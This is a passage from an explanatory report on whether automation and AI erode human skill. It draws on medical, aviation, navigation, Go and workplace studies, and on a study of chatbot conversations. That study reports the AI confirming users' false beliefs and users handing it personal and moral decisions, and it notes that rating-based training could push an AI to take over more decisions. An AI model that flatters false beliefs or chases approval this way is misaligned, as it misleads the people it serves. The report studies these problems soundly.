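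In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions. They called for rigorous trials with careful attention to control conditions and changes over time. They did not discuss the patient mix or the missing withdrawal times, both of which the original paper had listed among its limitations.

### Colonoscopy studies that found no decline

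Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
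| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more growths with AI. Most of the gain that seemed to remain afterwards disappeared once the researchers accounted for who did each examination, because some of those with lower detection rates did far fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced endoscopists' detection rate hardly changed. It was 28.3% before they used AI and could plausibly have been from about 23% to 31% afterwards. The study therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate one.

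The study also had limitations. Endoscopists estimated the size of each growth themselves, and the study counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed any decline in finding smaller ones. Less experienced endoscopists reached the last phase after an average of about two years. If they would normally have improved a great deal in that time, an unchanged detection rate could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

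Yuichi Mori, an author of both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that timing may explain the contradiction. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. The effect might therefore be a temporary change in behaviour that wears off when people stop using AI.

Evidence from Japan makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The endoscopists worked in both kinds of room, much as the Polish endoscopists worked on days with and without AI. Over three years, with 2,356 matched patients in each group, detection without AI did not decline, and it seemed to improve among endoscopists who had started with high detection rates.

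The Japanese researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but some differences remained. Endoscopists found invasive cancers in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI and 0.7% in the rooms with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and his colleagues argue that these large growths would have been easy to see without AI, so the groups probably differed in ways that the researchers had not measured. That is plausible, but such differences could also have hidden a decline. The endoscopists could also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

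In a typical trial of AI in medicine, the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it. If using AI makes them less careful with the other patients, the trial overstates AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit reported in earlier trials. In their Polish study, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate was 28.4% before the endoscopists began using AI.

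*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger American study, avoided this problem by comparing whole hospitals. It used data from more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, which had received AI in random order. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 hospitals still waiting for it, so at least some of the benefit of AI is real.

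Dominitz and colleagues could not test whether the endoscopists had become worse at working without AI, because they had no record of which examinations used it. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed worried about relying on AI too much. Together, the colonoscopy studies give some reason to suspect that AI affects attention in the short term, but little reason to believe experienced endoscopists quickly lose their ability to find growths.

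### Manual and mental skills in the cockpit

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues compare their finding to aviation, where they say too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues' simulator tests of 16 airline pilots only partly fit this comparison. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

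The pilots retained skills that relied mostly on perception and movement, which they had practised thousands of times early in their careers. They were weaker at skills that required them to work out what was happening and reason from it, which the flight computer normally does for them. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigational errors, so supervising a system may preserve a mental skill only in someone who keeps working through the problem alongside it.

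Colonoscopy also combines a manual skill, steering the tube round the bowel, with a mental one, searching it. The AI does not help with the steering. The Polish endoscopists failed to reach the far end of the bowel in 4 of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 8 of 648 afterwards, too few failures to reveal a trend. If AI does weaken a skill in colonoscopy, we should expect the searching to suffer. A clinic that monitored only how smoothly its endoscopists handled the equipment would then miss the decline.

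### An accounting firm without its software

Skill can also fade unnoticed because the work keeps getting done. Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who found this out when their firm removed software that had managed fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose value a company writes down over time.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, used this case to work out how the loss had built up:

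1. The software did the routine work reliably, so the accountants trusted it and had little reason to follow how it reached its results.
2. They paid less attention to what the task involved, to keeping up their own knowledge and to checking the output.
3. As they understood less, checking and working by hand became harder, so they relied on the software more.
4. The accounts still came out right. The accountants did not notice what they had forgotten, and their managers saw no need for training.
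5. The loss became visible only when the software was gone and the accounts still had to be done.

The third step in the case for deliberate upkeep, that weaker skill leads to more delegation, has the least direct evidence. Among the accountants, this seems to have happened mainly because they found the software's work harder and harder to follow. It did not require them to compare their own performance with the software's, as Huang and Vishnoi's learners do.

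The fourth step adds managers, whom a model of a single learner leaves out. Even an accountant who felt rusty might have struggled to get time for practice, because the firm had no bad results to justify the cost.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reconstructed this history from one firm, largely through interviews with people who already knew the outcome. Nobody had tested the accountants before the firm adopted the software. Staff turnover may also have contributed, because accountants who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the manual routines. The case shows that a working organisation can become dependent on its software without realising it, but not how often this happens or how much each step contributed.

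### Drivers who follow directions

Drivers who follow directions from a navigation system do not have to learn the streets. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives, then had them navigate virtual environments without it. Those who had used GPS more tended to have worse spatial memory.

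Dahmani and Bohbot examined whether people with a poor sense of direction use navigation systems more, and found that heavier users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. They also retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more since the first test had declined more steeply in the kind of memory used to form mental maps.

The follow-up is valuable because it compares people with their own earlier performance, which Casner and colleagues could not do. But it included only 13 people. In a group that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a study can detect only a very strong relationship and will probably overestimate the strength of any it detects. Use of satellite navigation was also not randomly assigned, so a driver whose memory was starting to fail for some other reason might well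 have begun using it more.

### Surgical trainees who watch the robot

Experienced endoscopists, pilots and accountants had learned their work before a machine took over part of it, but the surgical trainees in Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) were still learning. Beane observed trainees at five American teaching hospitals for two years and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more.

In traditional open surgery, a surgeon needs other people to help hold back tissue, cut and stitch, so trainees start with simple jobs and gradually take on more of the operation. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, and letting a slow beginner take over adds time and risk without helping the surgeon. As a result, many trainees mostly watched during robotic operations.

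Only a minority of surgical trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so by bending the rules of their training. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed with simulators and recordings, and found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning. It took time away from the rest of their education and may have exposed patients to some risk.

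The robot made no surgical decisions, but it deprived trainees of practice because the expert needed less help. The same thing happens when a lawyer or programmer uses AI for work that used to go to a junior colleague. The senior person's skill may be unaffected, so a study like the Polish one, which followed only experienced staff, would not detect the problem. Beane's method was suited to discovering how trainees lose practice, but he did not measure how much worse their later operations were. A hospital that reserved part of each operation for trainees might have had a different result.

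### Go players who got better

Professional players of the board game Go appear to have become more skilled after machines overtook them, which suggests that being overtaken does not always cause human skill to stagnate or decline. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Programs soon became much stronger than any human.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made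 more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

The researchers used an AI to judge play, so players could score higher just by imitating AI. This matters less in Go than it would elsewhere, because the programs reliably beat people and a move like theirs is probably a better move. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings, which would help less in unfamiliar positions. Still, the players had to remember and choose those moves without help, so their unaided performance did improve.

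The way Go players use AI differs from ordinary automation in three respects:

- **They still play unaided.** Tournament rules forbid help from a program, so a professional gets full practice in every game, however good the programs become.
- **They get a score.** A player who has weakened starts losing, and everyone can see it. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually hears nothing.
- **They study the machine's moves.** A player can first decide on a move and later find out what the program would have done, and why it was better. An endoscopist may see the AI's mark before having searched that part of the picture.

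The same technology could therefore build a skill or weaken it, depending on whether people use it to check their own attempt or to avoid making one. The Turkish mathematics trial supports this, since students did no worse in the exam when the tutor made them try the problems themselves. But Go differs from hospital work in all three respects, and professional players are also exceptionally motivated. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so we can't say whether, for example, scoring endoscopists on their unaided work would be enough.

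Copying these conditions in other fields would also have worse consequences than a lost game of Go. An endoscopist who works without a useful AI, for example, may miss a cancer. Go has preserved unaided play because the purpose of a tournament is a contest between people. Clinics, airlines and accounting firms exist to produce a result, so they will usually want to use automation.

### Limits of before-and-after comparison

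Researchers who compare people before and after automation must assume that those people would otherwise have stayed the same. Shin and colleagues can defend this assumption better than most, because they had more than six decades of games from before the change. A sudden rise after such a long flat period is unlikely to be a coincidence. Budzyń and colleagues had only three months of data from before the change, which is too short to show whether detection was already falling or normally dips in winter.

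The people or cases in a comparison can also change. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) used supervised mathematics placement tests from before and after the release of ChatGPT. These tests measure unaided ability better than homework, which a student can give to a chatbot. But different students take the test each year, and those who took it after ChatGPT's release had also lived through pandemic school closures. A change in scores could come from ChatGPT, the closures, or changes in who applies to university.

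Small numbers are a further problem, and a large number of cases can disguise them. The Polish study included 1,443 examinations without AI, but only 19 endoscopists at four centres, and the centres differed widely:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

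The published interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points is based on counting each patient as a separate observation, which is reasonable for describing these four centres. Predicting the effect at other clinics requires counting each centre as one observation, which leaves only four. The average change is then −6.3 points, with an interval from about −14 to +2, so the evidence is compatible with no effect at a typical clinic.

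The fall also varied between endoscopists. The five women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. More likely, a few endoscopists, or the centres where they worked, had an unusually good period before the AI arrived or an unusually bad one after it.

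Researchers could deal with most of these problems by randomly assigning whole clinics to use AI or not, as in the veterans' hospitals. All the clinics would regularly examine some randomly chosen patients without AI. If unaided detection fell only where endoscopists had been using AI, that would be strong evidence that using it had affected them. Researchers could then ask those endoscopists to search more carefully for a few weeks, to find out whether they had lost skill or just the habit of searching carefully.

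Such a study needs clinics that have not yet adopted the system, and these are becoming harder to find. The American veterans' health service bought the devices for all its hospitals after seeing the results from Dominitz and colleagues.

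## Accidents and outages in which people had to take over

Airliners carry flight recorders, so after a crash investigators can often work out almost second by second what the automation did and how the crew responded. Their reports make it possible to separate three causes of a failed takeover that people tend to run together:

1. The crew lacked the manual skill to do the task, because they had lost it or never learned it.
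2. The crew misunderstood what the automated system was doing.
3. The system's design made its state hard to see.

More practice flying by hand would help crews that lack the skill, but it would do little for a crew whose instruments gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. That problem needs a different remedy.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot was flying, and the autothrust system was controlling the engines. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes outside the aircraft that measure its speed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot and autothrust switched off.

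According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, the engines worked normally throughout. The crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust, using values from a table, until the speed readings were correct again. This took 29 seconds for the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds for the right-hand one.

Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to descend, but he didn't lower the nose enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Recovering requires pushing the nose down, but the pilot kept pulling it up.

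The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The investigators thought it was already too late to regain control by then, so the crew had had only about a minute to do so. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned, and all 228 people on board died.

Both co-pilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But that exercise followed a known script, without the burst of error messages that appeared over the Atlantic. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, expecting the warning. Neither had trained in flying by hand at cruising height, where the margin before a stall is much smaller, and ordinary flights gave them no chance to learn it.

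The evidence mainly suggests, then, that this crew had never learned to handle the aircraft at high altitude. Stall recovery is different, because student pilots learn its principles in their first hours of training. The safety rules relied on pilots still remembering it years later with hardly any practice, and this crew may have forgotten it.

The pilot flying may also have misunderstood the aircraft. An A330's computers normally stop the pilot from stalling it. The faulty speed readings had switched off that protection. His colleague read out a message about this, but he may not have taken it in. A pilot who believes an aircraft can't stall will probably take a stall warning for a false alarm. He may have thought they were going too fast, since he reduced the thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes.

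The displays and warnings made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected the conflict between the speeds, but the screen listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The flight director's cues disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes included a nose-up command. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so during part of the fall, lowering the nose brought the speed readings back and set off the warning, and raising the nose silenced it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the warning by pulling up.

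BEA investigators compared 17 events similar to Air France 447, in which crews rarely used the correct procedure and many thought the stall warning made no sense. As far as the airline and the authorities knew, none of these events involved a serious departure from the flight path. Confusion was common, but Air France 447 differed in that the pilot kept the nose up. The investigators could explain his first pull as a startled reaction, but could only list possible reasons why he persisted. This comparison is the best evidence in the case that handling skill mattered, although the other crews may have faced easier conditions.

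In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. According to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Air France was accused of not training crews for iced-up probes, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines about the fault. Both companies said they would appeal. The court did not accept pilot error as a sufficient explanation, though a verdict on legal responsibility can't settle how much each cause contributed.

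### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather, and nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the Boeing 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so they had to judge the descent by eye.

The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that instead made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions left the autothrottle switched on but no longer controlling the speed, though he expected it to do so.

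According to AIN's aviation news report *Asiana 214*, the aircraft sank through the correct path and slowed below its target speed about a mile and a half from the runway. The crew then had roughly 40 seconds left. The pilot pulled the nose up to stay on the path, and the aircraft slowed further. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and the instructor pushed the throttles forward four seconds later, too late for the aircraft to climb away. It struck a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died, according to the official US investigation, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

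Unlike the Air France crew, these pilots had a correct speed display and needed only to read it and add thrust. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, points out that some of the cues pilots use to judge an approach were misleading at first. The idle thrust and fast descent were signs of trouble, but the crew didn't act on them in time.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as a mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the speed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had explained it inadequately. These findings strongly support the view that the pilots misunderstood the system, and that its design made this easy to do.

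The investigators also found that the pilot had too little training in visual approaches, and they recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more, in training and on ordinary flights. They thought a pilot with more of this practice might have noticed the falling speed. That is reasonable, but they couldn't test it.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind and current. After a brief alarm, the only sign of the switch was a few small letters on the receiver's display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, which drifted further from the true ones.

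The officers had well over 30 hours to notice the error. They regularly plotted the ship's position, but they took each position from the same GPS receiver, so their plots always showed the ship on course. Comparing these positions with those from the ship's separate radio navigation receiver would have revealed the error. As they neared the coast, they saw a buoy on the radar and mistook it for the one they were expecting.

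The ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, roughly 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), none of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge and the company's failure to prepare them to use it, and criticised the bridge system's design. It did not attribute the grounding to a loss of seamanship. Checking a position by a second method is routine, and the officers presumably could have done it if they had seen a reason to. Their failure to check was a case of automation complacency, encouraged by a display that hardly changed when the GPS signal failed.

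### How much was lost skill

| Case | Time to act | Missing manual skill | Wrong picture of the system | Design that hid its state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | About a minute | Strong support, mostly for skill never learned | Strong support | Strong support |
| Asiana 214 | About 40 seconds | Some support | Strong support | Some support |
| Royal Majesty | Over 30 hours | Little or none | Strong support | Strong support |

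None of the three cases is clear evidence of deskilling, because nobody had measured the crews' abilities before automation took over their work. In all three, the crews misunderstood the system. That fits the simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots' hand-flying had held up better than their navigation.

This matters for deciding what to spend money on. Regular drills in navigating without GPS would hardly have helped the Royal Majesty's officers, who didn't know they needed to. A loud, lasting alarm would have helped, as would a rule requiring positions from two independent sources. On Air France 447, by contrast, a clear message about the speed readings might have ended the confusion, but the pilot would still have had to fly the aircraft by hand at an altitude where he had never done so.

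"Overreliance" is also partly a hindsight judgement. Officers who trusted the same equipment on earlier voyages would have arrived safely, and nobody would have investigated how often they checked it.

### When an AI service goes down

AI services also fail, though usually with less at stake. On 10 June 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and its rival Claude at the same time, so switching from one to the other would not have helped.

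Providers' incident reports give the times and technical causes of outages, but don't describe how customers got their work done. Press coverage relies heavily on complaints posted online, which are anecdotes and show little more than that people noticed the outage. The accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied are a much better documented case of people losing a system they had come to depend on.

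An outage could be a clearer test of skill than an accident, because users can easily tell that a chatbot has failed when it doesn't respond. If they then do badly, a lack of skill is a more likely explanation than it would be in an accident, although they may also lack the files or time they need.

Firms would still need a baseline from before they adopted the tool. Suppose a programmer finished 10 tasks a week before using AI and 14 with it. If the rate falls to 10 during an outage, the tool was useful and the programmer has lost no skill. If it falls to 7, the programmer may have lost skill. A firm that compares the outage only with the previous week would see a drop in both cases and might conclude both times that the programmer had become dependent on the tool. An outage of a few hours may not reveal either the tool's usefulness or a loss of skill, because many people will do something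 else until the service returns.

### Set against the safety record

Flying has become far safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who study airline safety, estimate that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell almost 40-fold, from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Even after the Asiana crash, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that automation had made aviation safer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

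It is unclear from the record how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training all got better over the same decades. Still, the large fall in deaths is evidence against the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

Accident reports can't show how often takeovers fail, because investigators mostly study flights that went wrong. One would also need to count successful takeovers, which are much less well documented. BEA investigators found that crews' own reports often failed to convey how serious incidents had been. Crashes that autopilots prevented also go unreported.

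Failed takeovers can also account for a larger share of crashes without becoming more common. If engineers eliminated most of the other causes, so that crashes fell from 100 a year to ten while failed takeovers stayed at four, their share would rise from 4% to 40%. Someone who read only the accident reports might wrongly conclude that pilots were losing their skills.

If automation prevents 50 crashes and contributes to four, airlines should keep it and also try to prevent the four. Airlines achieved their good safety record while regulators made pilots pass regular simulator checks and investigators published what had gone wrong, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen without these safeguards. An accounting firm or a hospital that automates without comparable checks can't assume that its results will improve in the same way.

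## Surveys, usage records and payroll data

Few employers outside aviation regularly test how well their staff work without automation. Most of what we know about skills in ordinary workplaces therefore comes from surveys, logs of conversations with chatbots, companies' own figures and payroll data.

### Worry about losing skills

IBM (2026) surveyed 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries between April and June 2026. Sixty percent worried about skill erosion, and three quarters of that group, or about 45% of all the employees, said AI had already begun to erode at least some of their skills. They named critical thinking most often as the skill in decline.

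It is unclear what these employees had noticed. According to People Matters, which covers human resources, IBM uses "skills erosion" to describe what happens when employees stop practising a skill because AI does the task. That definition refers to a lack of practice, which may not reduce their ability.

IBM also surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources and reports that they and the employees value different things. Of the HR heads, 71% called supervising, checking and overriding AI output the most essential skill, while only 29% of employees ranked judgement as important. But the two skills were worded differently. The gap was much smaller for critical thinking and problem framing, which 57% of HR heads and 49% of employees put among the skills that matter most.

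The best-known figures for health care come from a smaller survey, Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The polling company Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States over four days in March 2026, and found that 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer also sells clinical reference software, so it benefits if doctors distrust general-purpose chatbots. Deskilling was also a top concern in a larger survey of 1,692 physicians, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), according to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026).

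Ipsos asked only how concerned people were about deskilling, but Scientific American describes the figures as the share of doctors and nurses who worry about losing their own skills. Of the 254 patients in the survey, 68% were also concerned. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, so at least some respondents were worried about other people's skills.

Worry could still be useful if it made people practise more. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, it would then work like a penalty on delegation and could keep people from becoming dependent. Doctors show little sign of responding this way. The share who used AI at work several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, although Wolters Kluwer does not report whether the worried doctors were among the heavy users.

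### Self-rated thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers when they think critically about AI output. The workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The workers' thinking had also shifted from producing material towards checking facts, fitting the AI's output into their work and steering the task.

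Using less effort does not necessarily mean losing skill. Someone who asks an AI to reformat a table thinks less about tables but loses nothing of value. An expert may also report little effort after spotting in seconds a wrong answer that a novice would struggle over for an hour. The link between trusting a system and checking it less is more worrying, because it may be an early sign of automation complacency. But it could also be harmless, if people had checked the AI on similar tasks before and found it reliable.

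People are also poor judges of their own results. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Participants worked on four mathematical problems and could consult ChatGPT. On the hardest, 48% answered correctly, but the share who believed they had was about 35 percentage points higher. Only 21 to 36 people took part in each round. The researchers asked about confidence only when a participant had used ChatGPT, so the two percentages may describe somewhat different people. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so it gives reason to distrust self-ratings but can't show whether AI made them less accurate.

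Asking people about others avoids this problem, but their answers can mix up lost skills with skills never learned. The newsletter post *ep. 89. Cognitive Offloading to AI* describes an Anthropic study of 81,000 people, in which educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to report having seen "cognitive atrophy" firsthand. Anthropic's category included students who bypassed learning as well as loss of skill, so a teacher who received 30 essays written by a chatbot would have good evidence of bypassed learning without any evidence that students had lost skills.

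### A correlation with critical thinking

Unlike most surveys, Michael Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people assessed critical thinking as well as asking about AI use. According to *ep. 89. Cognitive Offloading to AI*, people who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, and the link was stronger among younger participants.

As in other surveys of this kind, people who were already weaker thinkers may use AI more. Young people may use AI more and score lower because they have had less education and experience. Some jobs and courses may also both encourage AI use and attract people who score lower.

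Age alone can't explain a link among people who are all young, but differences in education could, because the group may include both school-leavers and graduates.

### Conversations in which people hand over decisions

Chat logs record what people do with AI, so they avoid the problem of faulty self-assessment. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. They looked for three things:

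1. The AI confirms or encourages false beliefs.
2. The user lets the AI make moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
3. The user lets the AI make personal decisions or script personal messages, and seems to send the messages unchanged.

A small AI model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. No researcher read the conversations. To check the method, the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings on a test set, and the two were within one level of each other in over 95% of cases. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

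Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Handing over moral judgements and handing over personal decisions were less common, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 10,000 cases of each per day.

Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe in at least one respect, compared with about 5% in health care and under 1% in software development.

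The researchers also found people who regretted what they had done. Some had sent a message the AI wrote for them and later told it things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had followed the AI's guidance and acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the moderate or severe ones got a thumbs-up more often than usual. People may like definite answers. The advice may also have been good, or users may have rated it before finding out how it turned out. Whatever the reason, a company that trained its AI to earn high ratings could unintentionally train it to take over more decisions.

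The share of moderate or severe cases in this rated set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of people may have begun leaving ratings.

### A scale of dependence

The same study includes a scale for dependence on AI. It is a set of criteria for rating a conversation, and asks how well the user seems to manage without the AI:

| Level | What the rater looks for |
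|---|---|
| None | The AI is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it |
| Mild | The user checks the AI habitually or feels uncomfortable without it, but still copes |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without the AI, is distressed when it is unavailable and takes many problems to it |
| Severe | The user cannot function without the AI |

Intensive and compulsive use were the most common signs in the conversations at the top two levels. Some users consulted the AI before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first.

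This scale comes closer to measuring dependence than a count of hours spent with a chatbot, but it combines inability with distress. Someone may be upset to lose a chatbot and still do their work well. The accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied depended on their software without knowing it. They would have had nothing to complain about in a chat, so a rater would have placed them at "none".

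The researchers examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they couldn't tell whether a person's ability declined over time. They also couldn't tell whether the severe conversations came from many people or from a few who used the AI constantly.

### How much of the work people still do

Participation seems easier to measure than skill, because it concerns what people do rather than what they could do. But companies measure it in different ways. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision,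 up from under 1% in February.

Both companies sell AI and produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude led. The figures also can't be compared directly, because a person who decides what a program should do, has Claude write it and then corrects it may have led the work without writing any of the code.

The AI's share of output is also a poor guide to how much practice people get. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day, and an AI starts adding another 400. The AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer practises as much as before. If the total had stayed at 100 lines and the AI had written 80 of them, the engineer would have lost four fifths of their practice. Readers could tell these cases apart only if the company published how much code its engineers still write, along with the percentage.

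Estimates for whole companies are weaker still. In a survey described in FM magazine's *Organisational design, not skills, limits AI adoption*, chief executives said AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and they expected 48% by 2030. Few can have based their estimates of current use on records. According to People Matters, IBM found that only 26% of organisations clearly define which tasks people lead, which they do with AI's help and which AI does.

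A person who formally makes a decision may only be approving what the AI suggests. In another IBM study, described in *The Human Impact of AI* (Nair, 2026), more than half of employees said people fail to challenge AI when they should.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

People learn many skills in their first job, so a fall in entry-level hiring could reduce the number of skilled people years later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a fall in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then divided the ranking into five groups.

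Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment in the sample as a whole rose by about 6%.

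Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to support their own work. This fits the distinction between automation and augmentation that Brynjolfsson drew in *The Turing Trap*.

Remote work is a rival explanation, because people can do many AI-exposed jobs from home and employers may hesitate to hire beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar amounts of remote work, and did the same for other possible causes. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

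| Factors taken into account | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to higher interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| How much people work from home | 15.2 |
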